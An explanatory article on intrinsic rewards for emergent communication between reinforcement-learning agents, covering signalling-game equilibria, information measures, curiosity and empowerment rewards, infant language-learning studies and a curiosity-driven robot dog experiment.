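# Intrinsic rewards for communication among reinforcement-learning agents

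## Why agents ignore messages, and what an intrinsic reward is

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop during training, with no meanings fixed in advance. Researchers give two or more agents a channel, usually a handful of arbitrary symbols, and a task that goes better when the agents share what they know. The agents then learn by trial and error. Often they send symbols but none of them acts on the symbols, so the team does about as well as it would have without communicating. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for something besides the task, such as informing another agent or changing what it does. How an intrinsic reward could help depends on why the agents don't use the channel, which a very small game can show.

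Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, using rewards. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds it becomes more likely to take actions that brought high rewards. Its policy is the rule it currently follows, which gives each action a probability based on what the agent has observed. The agent learns to maximise the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less. In many tasks it has only partial observation, meaning that it can't observe everything that matters for the reward.

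### Four boxes and four symbols

A prize lies in one of four boxes, each equally likely. One agent, the speaker, sees which box holds the prize but cannot open any of them. It sends one of four symbols to the other agent, the listener, which sees only the symbol and the closed boxes and must open one box. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and each has a partial view. If the listener could see inside the boxes, the symbol would not increase its reward.

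This is a version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) describes it in four steps: the sender observes a state of the world, the sender picks a signal, the receiver sees the signal but not the state and picks an act, and both receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The signals have no fixed meanings at the start. The agents succeed as long as the speaker uses a different symbol for each box and the listener matches each symbol back to its box. With four boxes and four symbols, there are 24 equally good ways to do this.

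*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the learning with urns. The speaker has one urn for each box, filled with balls that carry symbols; the listener has one urn for each symbol, filled with balls that carry box numbers. Each draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, and after a win each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Each win makes the same pairing more likely to recur, so a protocol (the shared mapping from situations to messages and from messages to actions) can develop from early lucky draws.

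The accident differs from run to run, so the protocol does too. If two pairs have each learned a perfect code and then swap listeners, the new pairs win a quarter of the time, averaged over the 24 possible codes, which is exactly the rate for guessing. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured the same kind of drop in a simulated task where a flying observer signals to a ground vehicle which of four sectors holds the goal. Pairs trained together succeeded 98% of the time, while pairs assembled from different training runs succeeded 14% of the time.

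### An outcome in which nobody listens

Now suppose the speaker sends each symbol with probability 1/4, wherever the prize is, and the listener always opens box 1. The team wins 0.25 of its games. If only the speaker changes, adopting a perfect code, the win rate stays at 0.25 because the listener still opens box 1. If only the listener changes, opening box 3 on symbol 3 and so on, the win rate is still 0.25 because the symbols are unrelated to the prize's location. The win rate rises to 1 only if both switch to matching codes.

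This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, and game theorists call it babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends the result beyond the boxes example. When neither sending a message nor its content directly changes the payoffs, every equilibrium of the game without a channel remains an equilibrium once a channel is added, with agents sending random messages that everyone ignores. A training run that ends in babbling has therefore converged to the wrong equilibrium, and a wider channel will not help.

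*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) argues that in some tasks babbling persists, even though neither agent loses by changing and the first accidental correlation between symbol and prize could give the listener something to learn from. If a single action is best without communication, the listener should keep taking it as long as the messages are close to random.

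In the box example, suppose the prize is in box 1 with probability 0.4 and in each of the other three boxes with probability 0.2, so a listener without information opens box 1. The speaker sends the matching symbol with probability *q* and each of the other three symbols with probability (1 − *q*)/3. When symbol 2 arrives, box 2 is the better choice only if 0.2*q* exceeds 0.4(1 − *q*)/3, or *q* > 0.4. A random speaker has *q* = 0.25, so when *q* is between 0.25 and 0.4, the messages carry information but the listener still does best to ignore them.

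*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reports the opposite result, in a setting where babbling does not last. A learning algorithm observes a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message. A decision maker then picks a number, and both lose the squared distance between the pick and the true number. If the messages become even slightly correlated with the true number, the decision maker's pick moves slightly towards it, which raises the payoff and reinforces the correlation. All 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling reached at least 98% of the attainable payoff. But this decision maker has two advantages that are missing when two agents start out equally ignorant. It knows the algorithm's current policy and always replies optimally to it, and it can adjust its pick by small amounts, whereas a listener facing four boxes must choose one to open.

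Agents can also get stuck with a code that only partly works. Suppose the speaker sends symbol 1 for both box 1 and box 2, either symbol 2 or symbol 3 for box 3, and symbol 4 for box 4, and that the listener opens box 1 for symbol 1, box 3 for symbols 2 and 3, and box 4 for symbol 4. The team wins three games in four. No symbol makes the listener open box 2, so the speaker cannot do better by changing what it sends, and the listener cannot do better with the symbols it receives. Eccles and colleagues found similar traps in a game of searching four tunnels for treasure, where some speakers reported on only one tunnel and left the listener to search the rest.

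All this assumes that speaker and listener want the same thing. When they do not, the listener can be right to ignore messages. Garrido-Merchán works through a 1982 theorem by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the speaker wants the listener's estimate to exceed the truth by some bias *b*. The speaker can then credibly report only which of *N* intervals contains the truth, where 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, and 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or above, the speaker can only babble, meaning that the messages carry no information.

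### Two skills that pay only together

In the box game with equal odds, the difficulty has a compact form. Let the speaker send the matching symbol with probability 1/4 + ε and the listener open the matching box with probability 1/4 + δ, each spreading the remainder evenly. Working out the four cases gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{4}{3}\,\varepsilon\,\delta .$$

The gain is a product of one term for the speaker and one for the listener (δ), so if either is zero, improving the other doesn't change the score. If both terms have drifted to 0.05, the team wins 25.33% of its games instead of 25%, and it takes about 70,000 games for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the same speaker is paired with a listener that decodes perfectly (δ = 0.75), the team wins 30%, and about 300 games are enough to detect the difference.

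Researchers call this the joint exploration problem, in which each agent must find its half of the protocol by chance while the other is still searching for the matching half. Foerster and colleagues describe how a speaker can even learn to stop sending a useful message, because the speaker gets no reward when the listener misreads it.

Eccles and colleagues measured how often agents fail to learn to communicate. In one game, a speaker saw an image of a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who saw another digit and had to name the sum. With the task reward alone, none of 50 pairs learned to communicate. They ended at a reward of 0.1, which a pair can get without a channel. In the treasure game, agents learned a useful protocol in 28% of runs.

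Chauhan and Bera come closest to isolating the cause. In one of their tasks, a version of the box game with robot arms, two arms move a shared object. Only one arm has access to the target, a hidden variable with four values, and it can send 2 bits per decision, enough to identify the value. Over 25 runs, pairs with no channel succeeded 49% of the time and pairs that had to learn a code succeeded 56% of the time, a difference well within chance. Pairs given a scripted code of the same size succeeded 94% of the time, so 2 bits were enough. When the learning speakers started with a listener already trained on the scripted code, success rose to 86%. The comparison is not clean, since these pairs also inherited trained movement skills and had twice the training in total. Still, the channel could carry a working code, and the code lasted once it existed, but the agents could not find one from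 scratch.

Agents don't always have this difficulty. Chauhan and Bera's own learner and the six other published methods they tried all succeeded more than 90% of the time when the message was the only way for information to reach the listener, as with the flying observer. The arms may have more trouble because they can do passably without talking, so a half-formed code has to compete with a decent silent strategy, as in the game where box 1 was the favourite.

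A standard aid to exploration makes matters worse. Trainers often add an entropy bonus, a small payment for keeping the policy random so that the agent does not settle too early. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A speaker that sends four symbols equally often, whatever it sees, has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always sends the same symbol has an entropy of zero. If the first speaker starts to form a code, sending the matching symbol with probability 0.30 and each of the others with probability 0.233, its entropy for a given box falls to 1.99 bits. When the listener ignores the messages, this change earns no extra reward and slightly reduces the entropy bonus, so training only pushes the speaker back towards random symbols. Eccles and colleagues make the same point about entropy bonuses in general, but grant that exploration often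 needs them. Calvano and colleagues found a related effect even with their ideal decision maker. Because some messages were random experiments, the decision maker hedged, and no run reached full communication.

The severity of these problems depends on what the agents share during training. In independent learning, each agent treats the other as part of its environment and learns only from its own rewards. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is exactly right when the other agent's policy is frozen but wrong while that agent is also learning. For example, a speaker may find that sending symbol 2 gets the listener to open box 3, but the listener may then change how it responds to that symbol. Foerster and colleagues had to turn off experience replay, the reuse of stored past rounds, in their independent learners because the old rounds had become misleading.

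Their other method, differentiable inter-agent learning, connects the two networks during training. The speaker sends real numbers, which the system replaces with discrete symbols by rounding once training is over. When the listener makes an error, the training procedure computes how a small change in the message would have reduced it and adjusts the speaker to match. An independent speaker, by contrast, learns only whether the symbol it sent earned a reward. This more detailed feedback makes protocols much easier to find, but if the listener's output does not depend on the message at all, the computed adjustment is zero.

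The drawback is that the agents are no longer separate learners. Eccles and colleagues object that the method in effect models several agents as one. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research*, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) add that centralised training is biologically implausible, which limits its use for studying how language arose. They say decentralised training performs worse but exposes the instability that any real population would have to overcome. Intrinsic rewards are of most interest for agents that, like a child and a parent, cannot send error derivatives to each other.

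### Measuring what is sent and what is heeded

Before paying agents to communicate, one needs a number that goes up when they do. Mutual information is the usual choice. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Before any message, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about which box holds the prize. A perfect code removes all of it, so the mutual information between box and symbol is 2 bits. A code with one symbol for boxes 1 and 2 and another for boxes 3 and 4 removes only 1 bit, so its mutual information is 1 bit. When the speaker babbles, the symbols are unrelated to the box and the mutual information is zero.

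The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose a listener with no message would open each of four boxes with probability 0.25, and on receiving symbol 3 opens box 3 with probability 0.7 and each other box with probability 0.1. The divergence of the second policy from the first is 0.64 bits. If the symbol makes the listener certain to open box 3, the divergence is 2 bits. Reversing the order of the policies in this last case makes the divergence infinite, because the policy with the message gives three boxes zero probability. The mutual information between symbol and action is the average, over symbols, of the divergence of the listener's policy on that symbol from its overall policy.

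Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use two terms for the two halves of communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or done. An agent shows positive listening if there is some message that changes its behaviour, compared with receiving a blank. Either can occur without the other, and both together do not guarantee success:

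| Speaker | Listener | Box–symbol information | Symbol–action information | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | always opens box 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| perfect code | always opens box 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| random | opens the box with the symbol's number | 0 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| box *k* gives symbol *k* | opens the box after *k* | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |
| box *k* gives symbol *k* | opens box *k* | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

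In the fourth row, the speaker and listener both score the maximum, but the team does worse than if it had ignored the channel. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training loss of such games in the same way, into a part that rewards information in the messages and a part that brings the speaker's and listener's interpretations of them into agreement.

Signalling without listening happens in practice. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small payoff tables that changed every round, with a penalty-free message before each move. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, as an announcement of intent would. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that receivers could learn nothing from it, the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own action was still 0.198 in the smallest games, against 0.202 with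 the channel intact. The correlation arose because one network produced both the action and the message from shared internal features. With separate networks, the mutual information dropped to 0.028.

Any scheme that rewards a speaker for its effect on a listener is vulnerable to listening without signalling (the third row). Eccles and colleagues observe that, for a fixed listener, the most influential messages need not be related to what the speaker has seen.

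### Rewards that do not come from the task

An extrinsic reward is one that the task or environment gives, like the 1 for finding the prize. An intrinsic reward is an added one, computed from the agents' own predictions, policies or messages instead of from task success. The agent usually learns from a weighted sum,

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t ,$$

where β sets how much the addition counts. The appeal for communication is visible in the product εδ. The task pays nothing for ε until δ exists, but an intrinsic reward can pay for ε, or for δ, on its own. (An auxiliary loss, an extra objective that training applies directly to the network's weights, can do the same job without being a reward; the losses that enforce signalling and listening are of this type.)

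The best-known family is the curiosity reward, which pays an agent for meeting what it cannot yet predict or for getting better at predicting it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the first kind. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its present observation *x* and action *a*, and its reward is the surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model gave to what then happened:

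$$r^{\text{int}}_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big).$$

Here φ is a compressed description of the observation. In practice, the squared distance between the predicted and actual descriptions replaces the logarithm. Agents with only this reward outscored random play in about three quarters of 48 Atari games.

Prediction error has a known flaw as an intrinsic reward. An agent that controls a source of randomness can keep rewarding itself without making progress, as Burda and colleagues demonstrated in a maze where the agent controlled a television. A babbling speaker and the prize are both sources of randomness. A listener that opens boxes blindly, and predicts a 1-in-4 chance of success each time, receives 2 bits of surprisal when it wins and 0.42 when it loses, so it averages 0.81 bits per game indefinitely.

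Learning progress avoids this by paying for the change in error and not its level. If $\bar e_t$ is the average error over a recent window and $\bar e_{t-\tau}$ the average over an earlier one,

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \bar e_{t-\tau} - \bar e_t .$$

Some versions measure progress by the change in success instead of error, or take the absolute value of the change so that forgetting also attracts the agent's attention. The blind listener's error stays at 0.81 bits, so its progress is zero and it gets no intrinsic reward from the game. If it begins to decode the symbols, its error falls and it earns a reward, which stops once the code is perfect. A 2020 survey by Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer found that very few studies of emergent communication between reinforcement learners had used curiosity.

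Empowerment pays for control. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,O' \mid s),$$

where *s* is the agent's situation, *A* its action and *O′* a later observation, and the maximum runs over all the ways it could choose its actions. For a speaker that watches which box gets opened, empowerment is 2 bits if the listener obeys the symbols and zero if it ignores them. It is also 2 bits with the listener that always opens the next box along, because what counts is control and not a good outcome. The social influence reward, which pays an agent for changing what another one does, belongs here: *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls it a social form of empowerment.

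The remaining family pays for mutual information between agents under the policies they actually have, with no maximum taken. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the speaker

$$r'_t = r_t + \beta\, I(A^1;O^2),$$

where $A^1$ is the speaker's action and $O^2$ is the listener's observation. They compute the information term by adding the entropies of the two variables and subtracting the entropy of the pair taken together. The choice of variables decides what the agent gets paid for. In the box game this reward is at its maximum when the speaker sends all four symbols evenly and at random, since the listener does observe each one. It rewards a working channel and is indifferent to meaning, which suits the problem Lo and colleagues had set: their agents must first find telephone booths in a maze, and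 only then can the speaker, which alone knows which of two exits is the right one, learn to tell the listener. Even for that purpose the reward fell short. The way they computed it, standing in a booth paid as much as using the telephone, so they had to add the same quantity again as a loss on the policy itself.

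## What curiosity does for children learning language

Designers of intrinsic rewards often use children as an example, because children learn to communicate without anyone scoring their messages. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer cite theoretical proposals by Oller (2000) and by Oudeyer and Smith (2015) that curiosity-driven exploration helps children acquire language and helped humans evolve it. On this view, infants play with their voices for the sake of it, and communication develops from the sounds they make. The same survey describes Michael Tomasello's theory that language grew out of collaboration, which has little to do with curiosity, so a designer who followed Tomasello would reward different behaviour from one who followed Oller.

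Pointing shows how hard it can be to tell children's motives for communicating apart. A one-year-old who points at a dog may be asking what it is, or may just want a parent to look at it too. *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy* lists four motives that researchers have distinguished: requesting an object, requesting information, sharing an attitude, and giving a partner information they need. Babbling adds the pleasure of making a sound and seeing what happens. For designing rewards, it is enough to distinguish three motives: curiosity about the world, which asking can satisfy; pleasure in producing sounds and effects; and a wish to share attention with someone.

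### Asking about the world

In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn* (Begus, Gliga and Southgate, 2014), an experimenter held up two unfamiliar objects until a 16-month-old pointed at one. She then demonstrated once what one of the objects was for, for example by brushing her hair with it. On two trials she used the object the infant had pointed at, and on two she used the other one. Ten minutes later, the 16 infants copied 13 of the actions on chosen objects (40.6%) and 4 of those on ignored objects (12.5%). They had watched both kinds of demonstration almost without looking away.

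The infants may have learned less about the ignored objects because getting no answer to their pointing discouraged them. To check, Begus and colleagues tested 34 more infants. Half always saw the object they had pointed at, and half saw single objects with no choice to make, so no infant's pointing went unanswered. The infants who chose copied 26.0% of the actions, and the others copied 12.2%. This suggests that infants learn better when the adult responds about the object they pointed at, but the evidence is weak because the p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The infants also learned what the objects do, not what they are called. Begus and colleagues grant that the infants may have been pointing to get the object rather than to ask about it. An earlier experiment by Begus and Southgate makes asking more plausible,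 since infants of the same age pointed less at new objects when the adult had just misnamed familiar ones.

Letting children choose which words they hear has mostly not helped them learn those words. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (Ackermann, Lo and colleagues, 2020), two- to four-year-olds tapped whichever of two unfamiliar objects they wanted to hear named. Each child had a partner of similar age who saw the same objects and heard the same names at the same times, but could not choose. Among 130 German-speaking children, those who could not choose did better when the app later asked them to find the named objects. The same was true of 32 Malay-speaking children, although a measure of where they looked showed no difference between the two groups.

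Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning*, had infants choose objects by looking instead of tapping. They tested 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months. For a third of them, looking at an object for 0.7 seconds made the computer name it. Another third saw a sequence that another infant had produced this way, and the rest saw a random sequence. The researchers predicted that the infants who chose would learn best, but all three groups learned the words at better than chance rates, with no detectable benefit from choosing. This does not prove that there is no benefit, because the researchers had planned to stop early if the evidence favoured either side by ten to one, and testing ran to its maximum.

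Caunt, Dordoy and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Knowledge*, call the evidence on curiosity and word learning mixed. They suggest that choosing can take a small child more effort than it saves, and they cite studies in which control helped preschoolers when the choices had more structure or the children got feedback. It may also matter that a person answered the child's gesture in the pointing experiments, whereas the tablet and the eye tracker responded to a tap or a look, and a child can look at something without asking about it. If that explains the pattern, the benefit comes from getting an answer from somebody rather than from controlling the input, but none of these experiments compares the two directly.

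The evidence on what holds infants' attention is stronger, and it bears on which formula a designer should copy. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a screen that lifted repeatedly to reveal either a toy or an empty space. A statistical model calculated each event's surprisal, the negative log probability from the previous section, from the counts so far. If the toy has appeared four times in a row, the model gives it a 5/6 probability of appearing again, which is a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while an empty space would have a surprisal of 2.58 bits. Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42. The effect was small in this experiment, where an event one standard deviation from average surprisal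 raised the chance of looking away by 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, the increase was 43% when the model took the order of events into account.

A reward equal to surprisal does not fit infants' preference for moderate surprise well, because the reward keeps rising at levels of surprise where infants lose interest. Infants might prefer moderate surprise itself, or they might prefer events that teach them something, which tend to be moderately surprising.

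de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, separate surprise from learning. Eight-month-olds watched a shape that reappeared in one of four places, usually the same one. For each appearance the researchers computed how far it should shift an ideal learner's beliefs, using the KL divergence. If the learner starts with 25% on each place and ends with 40% on one and 20% on each of the others, the information gain is 0.08 bits. Infants looked longer when the gain was larger, and surprise did not predict their looking. An event can be very surprising and still teach almost nothing, for instance when a learner already knows that the shape strays at random now and then.

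The same researchers gave 60 of these children an intelligence test at three and a half. The infants whose looking had followed information gain most closely later scored higher, but verbal comprehension was the only part of the test with a significant link. This is the closest these experiments come to connecting infant curiosity with language, and the evidence is weak. The preregistered linear analysis showed no relation (p = 0.27), and the link appeared only in a more flexible model, where it came from the 20 most curious infants.

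Older children also seem to choose activities in which they expect to improve. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 87 children played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen with three characters and could switch between them at will. When the children switched, they tended to pick the character that was newer to them or the one for which a model predicted their guesses would improve most. The size of the expected error made no difference. The evidence that learning progress guided their choices is modest (p = 0.04), and as a group the children did not get better at the game. Only the better players tended to leave a character when their progress slowed.

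A reward modelled on this motive would therefore depend on information gain or learning progress about the world, and messages would matter only as a way of achieving it. In the box game, this gives the listener a reason to heed informative messages, and to ask for them if the game allows questions, but it gives the speaker no reason to answer. This kind of curiosity also can't be enough for language by itself, since *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports a similar preference in monkeys.

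### Making sounds and getting a response

Infants practise with their voices long before they can ask anything. By about three months they vary pitch and loudness, and by seven months they alternate consonants and vowels much as adults do, according to *Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication*. The early practice doesn't seem to depend on having a listener. *Evolutionary Background of Precise Vocal–Respiratory Temporal Coordination in Human Infants* reports that until around six months, infants' spontaneous sounds mainly grow longer, probably because infants get better at sustaining a sound while breathing out. After that, infants increasingly time their sounds to fit those of adults.

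In 2003 the psychologist Michael Goldstein, with Andrew King and Meredith West, tested how adults' responses affect the sounds eight-month-old babies make. Each mother and baby had three ten-minute sessions. In the first and last they played freely. In the middle one, mothers in one group smiled at and touched their babies whenever the babies made a sound, without speaking. A control group of 15 mothers did the same things on cue from Goldstein, whatever their babies were doing, so that both sets of babies got equal amounts of attention. KSL, a news outlet in Utah, reported that the first group of babies vocalised more and better, while the control babies stayed the same. The change lasted into the final session. The babies' sounds became more like speech even though, as Science News' *Babble Rousers* stresses, the mothers had offered no sounds to imitate.

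A follow-up found that babies also pick up the form of what they hear if it comes as a reply. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes how nine-month-olds made more vowel-like sounds when their mothers answered their babbling with vowels, and more consonant–vowel syllables when their mothers answered with words of that pattern. Babies who heard recorded replies that were not timed to their babbling picked up neither pattern.

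In the terms of the previous section, the control babies received the same smiles, but the smiles carried no information about what the babies had just done. The result is weaker support than it appears for rewarding agents for their effects, as empowerment and the social influence reward do, because a smile is pleasant in itself. A baby that gets one after each sound may be learning to make sounds for smiles, as an animal works for food. In that case the smile is an extrinsic reward, and the experiment doesn't show that babies also take pleasure in having an effect.

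The solitary babbling of the first six months fits better with learning progress applied to the infant's own voice. Researchers have also used this kind of learning progress to drive simulated vocal development, but it does not carry over easily to most experiments with artificial agents. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer note that the usual channel delivers each symbol directly to the other agents. An agent with four symbols can produce all of them perfectly from the first step, so it has no need for the practice through which a child learns to move jaw, tongue and lips to make a syllable.

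### Wanting someone else to look

Tomasello holds that humans, unlike other apes, find it rewarding to share goals and attention. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) combine this view with Colwyn Trevarthen's observations of mothers with infants of two to three months. Mother and infant take turns. The mother tries to catch the infant's eye, mirrors its expressions, and holds back when it seems ready to make a sound. Trevarthen called this primary intersubjectivity, meaning contact between two people that is not about a third thing. Joint attention to objects, pointing and eventually language come later.

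Some of the evidence for such a motive comes from experiments that interrupt the contact between infant and caregiver. Infants become very distressed when a caregiver suddenly keeps a blank face, and also when they see the caregiver over a video link with a 30-second delay. The delayed video still shows a friendly face, so the distress must come from the lost connection between what the infant does and what the caregiver does. But an infant that merely enjoyed having effects would lose just as much, so we can't tell from these experiments whether infants want company or control.

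Studies of pointing separate the motives a little better. *Who Leads and Who Follows* compares two findings. Liszkowski and colleagues found that 12-month-olds point more when an adult shares their interest than when the adult does not, which fits a motive to share. Kovács and colleagues found that infants of the same age point even more when the adult tells them something new about the object, which fits a motive to ask. The same child could well have both motives. Infants also point when they learn nothing from doing so. In another of Liszkowski's experiments, they pointed more at an object when an adult was looking for it and had not seen it fall. Meng and Hashiya (2014), in *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States*, had 32 infants aged 13 to 18 months play with one object together with the experimenter and with another while she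 was away. They interpret the infants' later pointing as a possible case of spontaneous informing.

To turn this motive into a reward, a designer has to define sharing, and Fernando and colleagues quote Kaplan and Hafner's complaint that Tomasello is elusive on this point. On one reading, the designer would reward both agents when each responds to the other. Fernando and colleagues tried roughly this with simulated agents, after a curiosity reward alone had given the agents no preference for each other's company. On another reading, the designer would reward a speaker when the listener ends up knowing more. This is stricter than rewarding influence, because a speaker can influence a listener without telling it anything true. Of the three motives, only sharing gives a speaker a reason to tell the truth to someone who needs it.

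### Joining a language and inventing one

A curious child can learn a word by pointing at something because the adult already has a word for it. Two untrained agents have no such word, so the listener's curiosity cannot lead to one. As the box game showed, a speaker's first slightly informative messages bring a noticeable reward only when the listener can already decode them. The closest artificial counterpart to a child is probably the learner that Chauhan and Bera paired with a listener already trained on a scripted code. That learner did far better than those that started from nothing.

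Adults also make themselves easy to learn from. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes a feedback loop in which adults reply more often to sounds that resemble speech, and infants make more such sounds after a reply. Mothers also match the complexity of their babies' sounds. *Endogenous oscillatory rhythms and interactive contingencies jointly influence infant attention* finds that caregivers mostly react to shifts in infants' attention, and that when an infant looks at an object for longer, so does the adult. The adult does much of the coordinating, guided by a good idea of where the exchange should end up. An experiment that gives two agents the same curiosity reward leaves out this adult role, because it models both agents as infants.

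The best reply to this objection is that deaf children who grow up without a sign language invent gesture systems of their own, known as homesign. Fernando and colleagues take this as rough evidence for an inborn drive to communicate, but they note that these children can watch people who have a language, and that those people interact with them from birth. Homesign therefore shows that invention doesn't require an existing code to copy, but it doesn't show whether invention could happen between partners who are all beginners.

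### Whether these rewards amount to curiosity

Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, argue that the usual rewards match biological curiosity poorly. They start from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's distinction between diversive exploration, which relieves boredom, and specific curiosity, which is the wish to know one particular thing. For example, someone reading a novel that mentions an unexplained dark splash on a white wall wants to know how it got there. She knows what walls and fluids are, so she can form an idea of what is missing and plan how to find it, by reading on or by asking someone who has finished the book.

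Ady and colleagues draw five properties of specific curiosity from such cases. It is directed at something the learner knows it does not know. It stops when the learner finds out. People seek it out voluntarily, as when the reader goes back to the shop for another novel. It is transient, so a distraction can end it. Over the long run, it produces coherent knowledge. Ady and colleagues argue that agents built on existing methods would not show this full range of behaviour. The box game supports this for at least one method, because the blind listener with a surprisal reward has no particular question to answer and is never satisfied.

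Defenders of these rewards have several answers. A reward for learning progress stops once there is nothing left to learn, and infants and four-year-olds behave roughly as if they followed it. Ady and colleagues also built their own demonstration as a reinforcement-learning agent in a small grid world, so they object to the rewards and mechanisms people have used, not to the whole approach. It is also debatable whether infants have specific curiosity at all. The philosopher Ilhan Inan argues that children without language can seek only novelty and sensation, in which case simple rewards would be a fair model of them. Ady and colleagues call that conclusion hasty, and infants who point less when the adult seems ignorant do seem to want an answer. Finally, an engineer can say that a reward needn't resemble anything in a child as long as the agents end up communicating. That position is reasonable,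 but anyone who takes it can't also cite children as evidence that the reward will work.

For communication, the most serious omission is probably directedness, meaning curiosity about a particular piece of information. Learning progress indicates which activity an agent should stay with, but not what information the agent lacks or who might have it. A listener that wants to know which box holds the prize has a reason to turn to the one agent that can see inside.

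## Robots and word games driven by learning progress

Early simulations of how language forms usually gave the agents a motive to communicate from the start. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) asked whether curiosity could lead a machine without such a motive to communicate. They put a robot dog on a play mat with two toys and a second robot, and rewarded it only for getting better at predicting its own sensor readings. By the end of a run of about half a day, the robot had turned from the toys to making sounds at the other robot.

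### A robot dog on a play mat

The learner was an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. It acted by setting seven numbers. Two turned its head, two set the direction and speed of a swipe with a front leg, one made it kneel and move its mouth, and two set the pitch and length of a sound. It had five sensor readings. Three were yes-or-no readings of whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its nose. The other two gave the pitch and length of any sound it heard. The robot had no information about what these numbers stood for, so it had to discover, for example, that turning its head changed what was in view.

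The mat had an elephant ear that the robot could bite and a hanging toy that it could hit but not bite. The second AIBO, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call the adult, stood out of reach and ran a fixed program. It copied the learner's sounds at a lower pitch, but only if the learner was facing it while making them.

At each step the learner predicted its next five readings from its current readings and its action, and measured the squared error. It sorted situations into what Oudeyer and Kaplan call regions, each with its own predictor and list of errors. At first a single region covered everything. Once a region held more than a set number of examples, the learner split it in two at some value of one sensor or motor variable, choosing the split that made the outcomes within each part most alike. One part might hold the moments when the head pointed left, and the other part the rest.

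The reward was the learning progress, or fall in average error, in the region where the robot had just acted. The program averaged that region's latest 26 errors and compared the result with the same average taken 15 errors earlier. The robot looked only one step ahead. It listed some candidate actions, looked up the region each one fell in, and took the one whose region had shown the most progress recently. In 35% of cases it acted at random, which allowed it to return to neglected regions.

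### Three activities with different error histories

To see how this reward directs the robot, suppose the mat also has a radio that plays unpredictable sounds, and the robot has tried three activities six times each. To keep the arithmetic short, progress here is the average of the first three errors minus the average of the last three for each activity.

| Activity | First three errors | Last three errors | Averages | Progress |
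|---|---|---|---|---|
| biting the ear | 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0 |
| listening to the radio | 0.52, 0.47, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0 |
| vocalising at the adult | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.55, then 0.35 | 0.20 |

The robot has mastered biting and can't learn to predict the radio, so neither activity is rewarded, and it keeps vocalising at the adult. A reward for prediction error would keep the robot at the radio, like the agent with the television, and a reward for accuracy would keep it biting the ear. Vocalising also stops being rewarded once its prediction error settles at a low level, which gives the robot an incentive to try something else.

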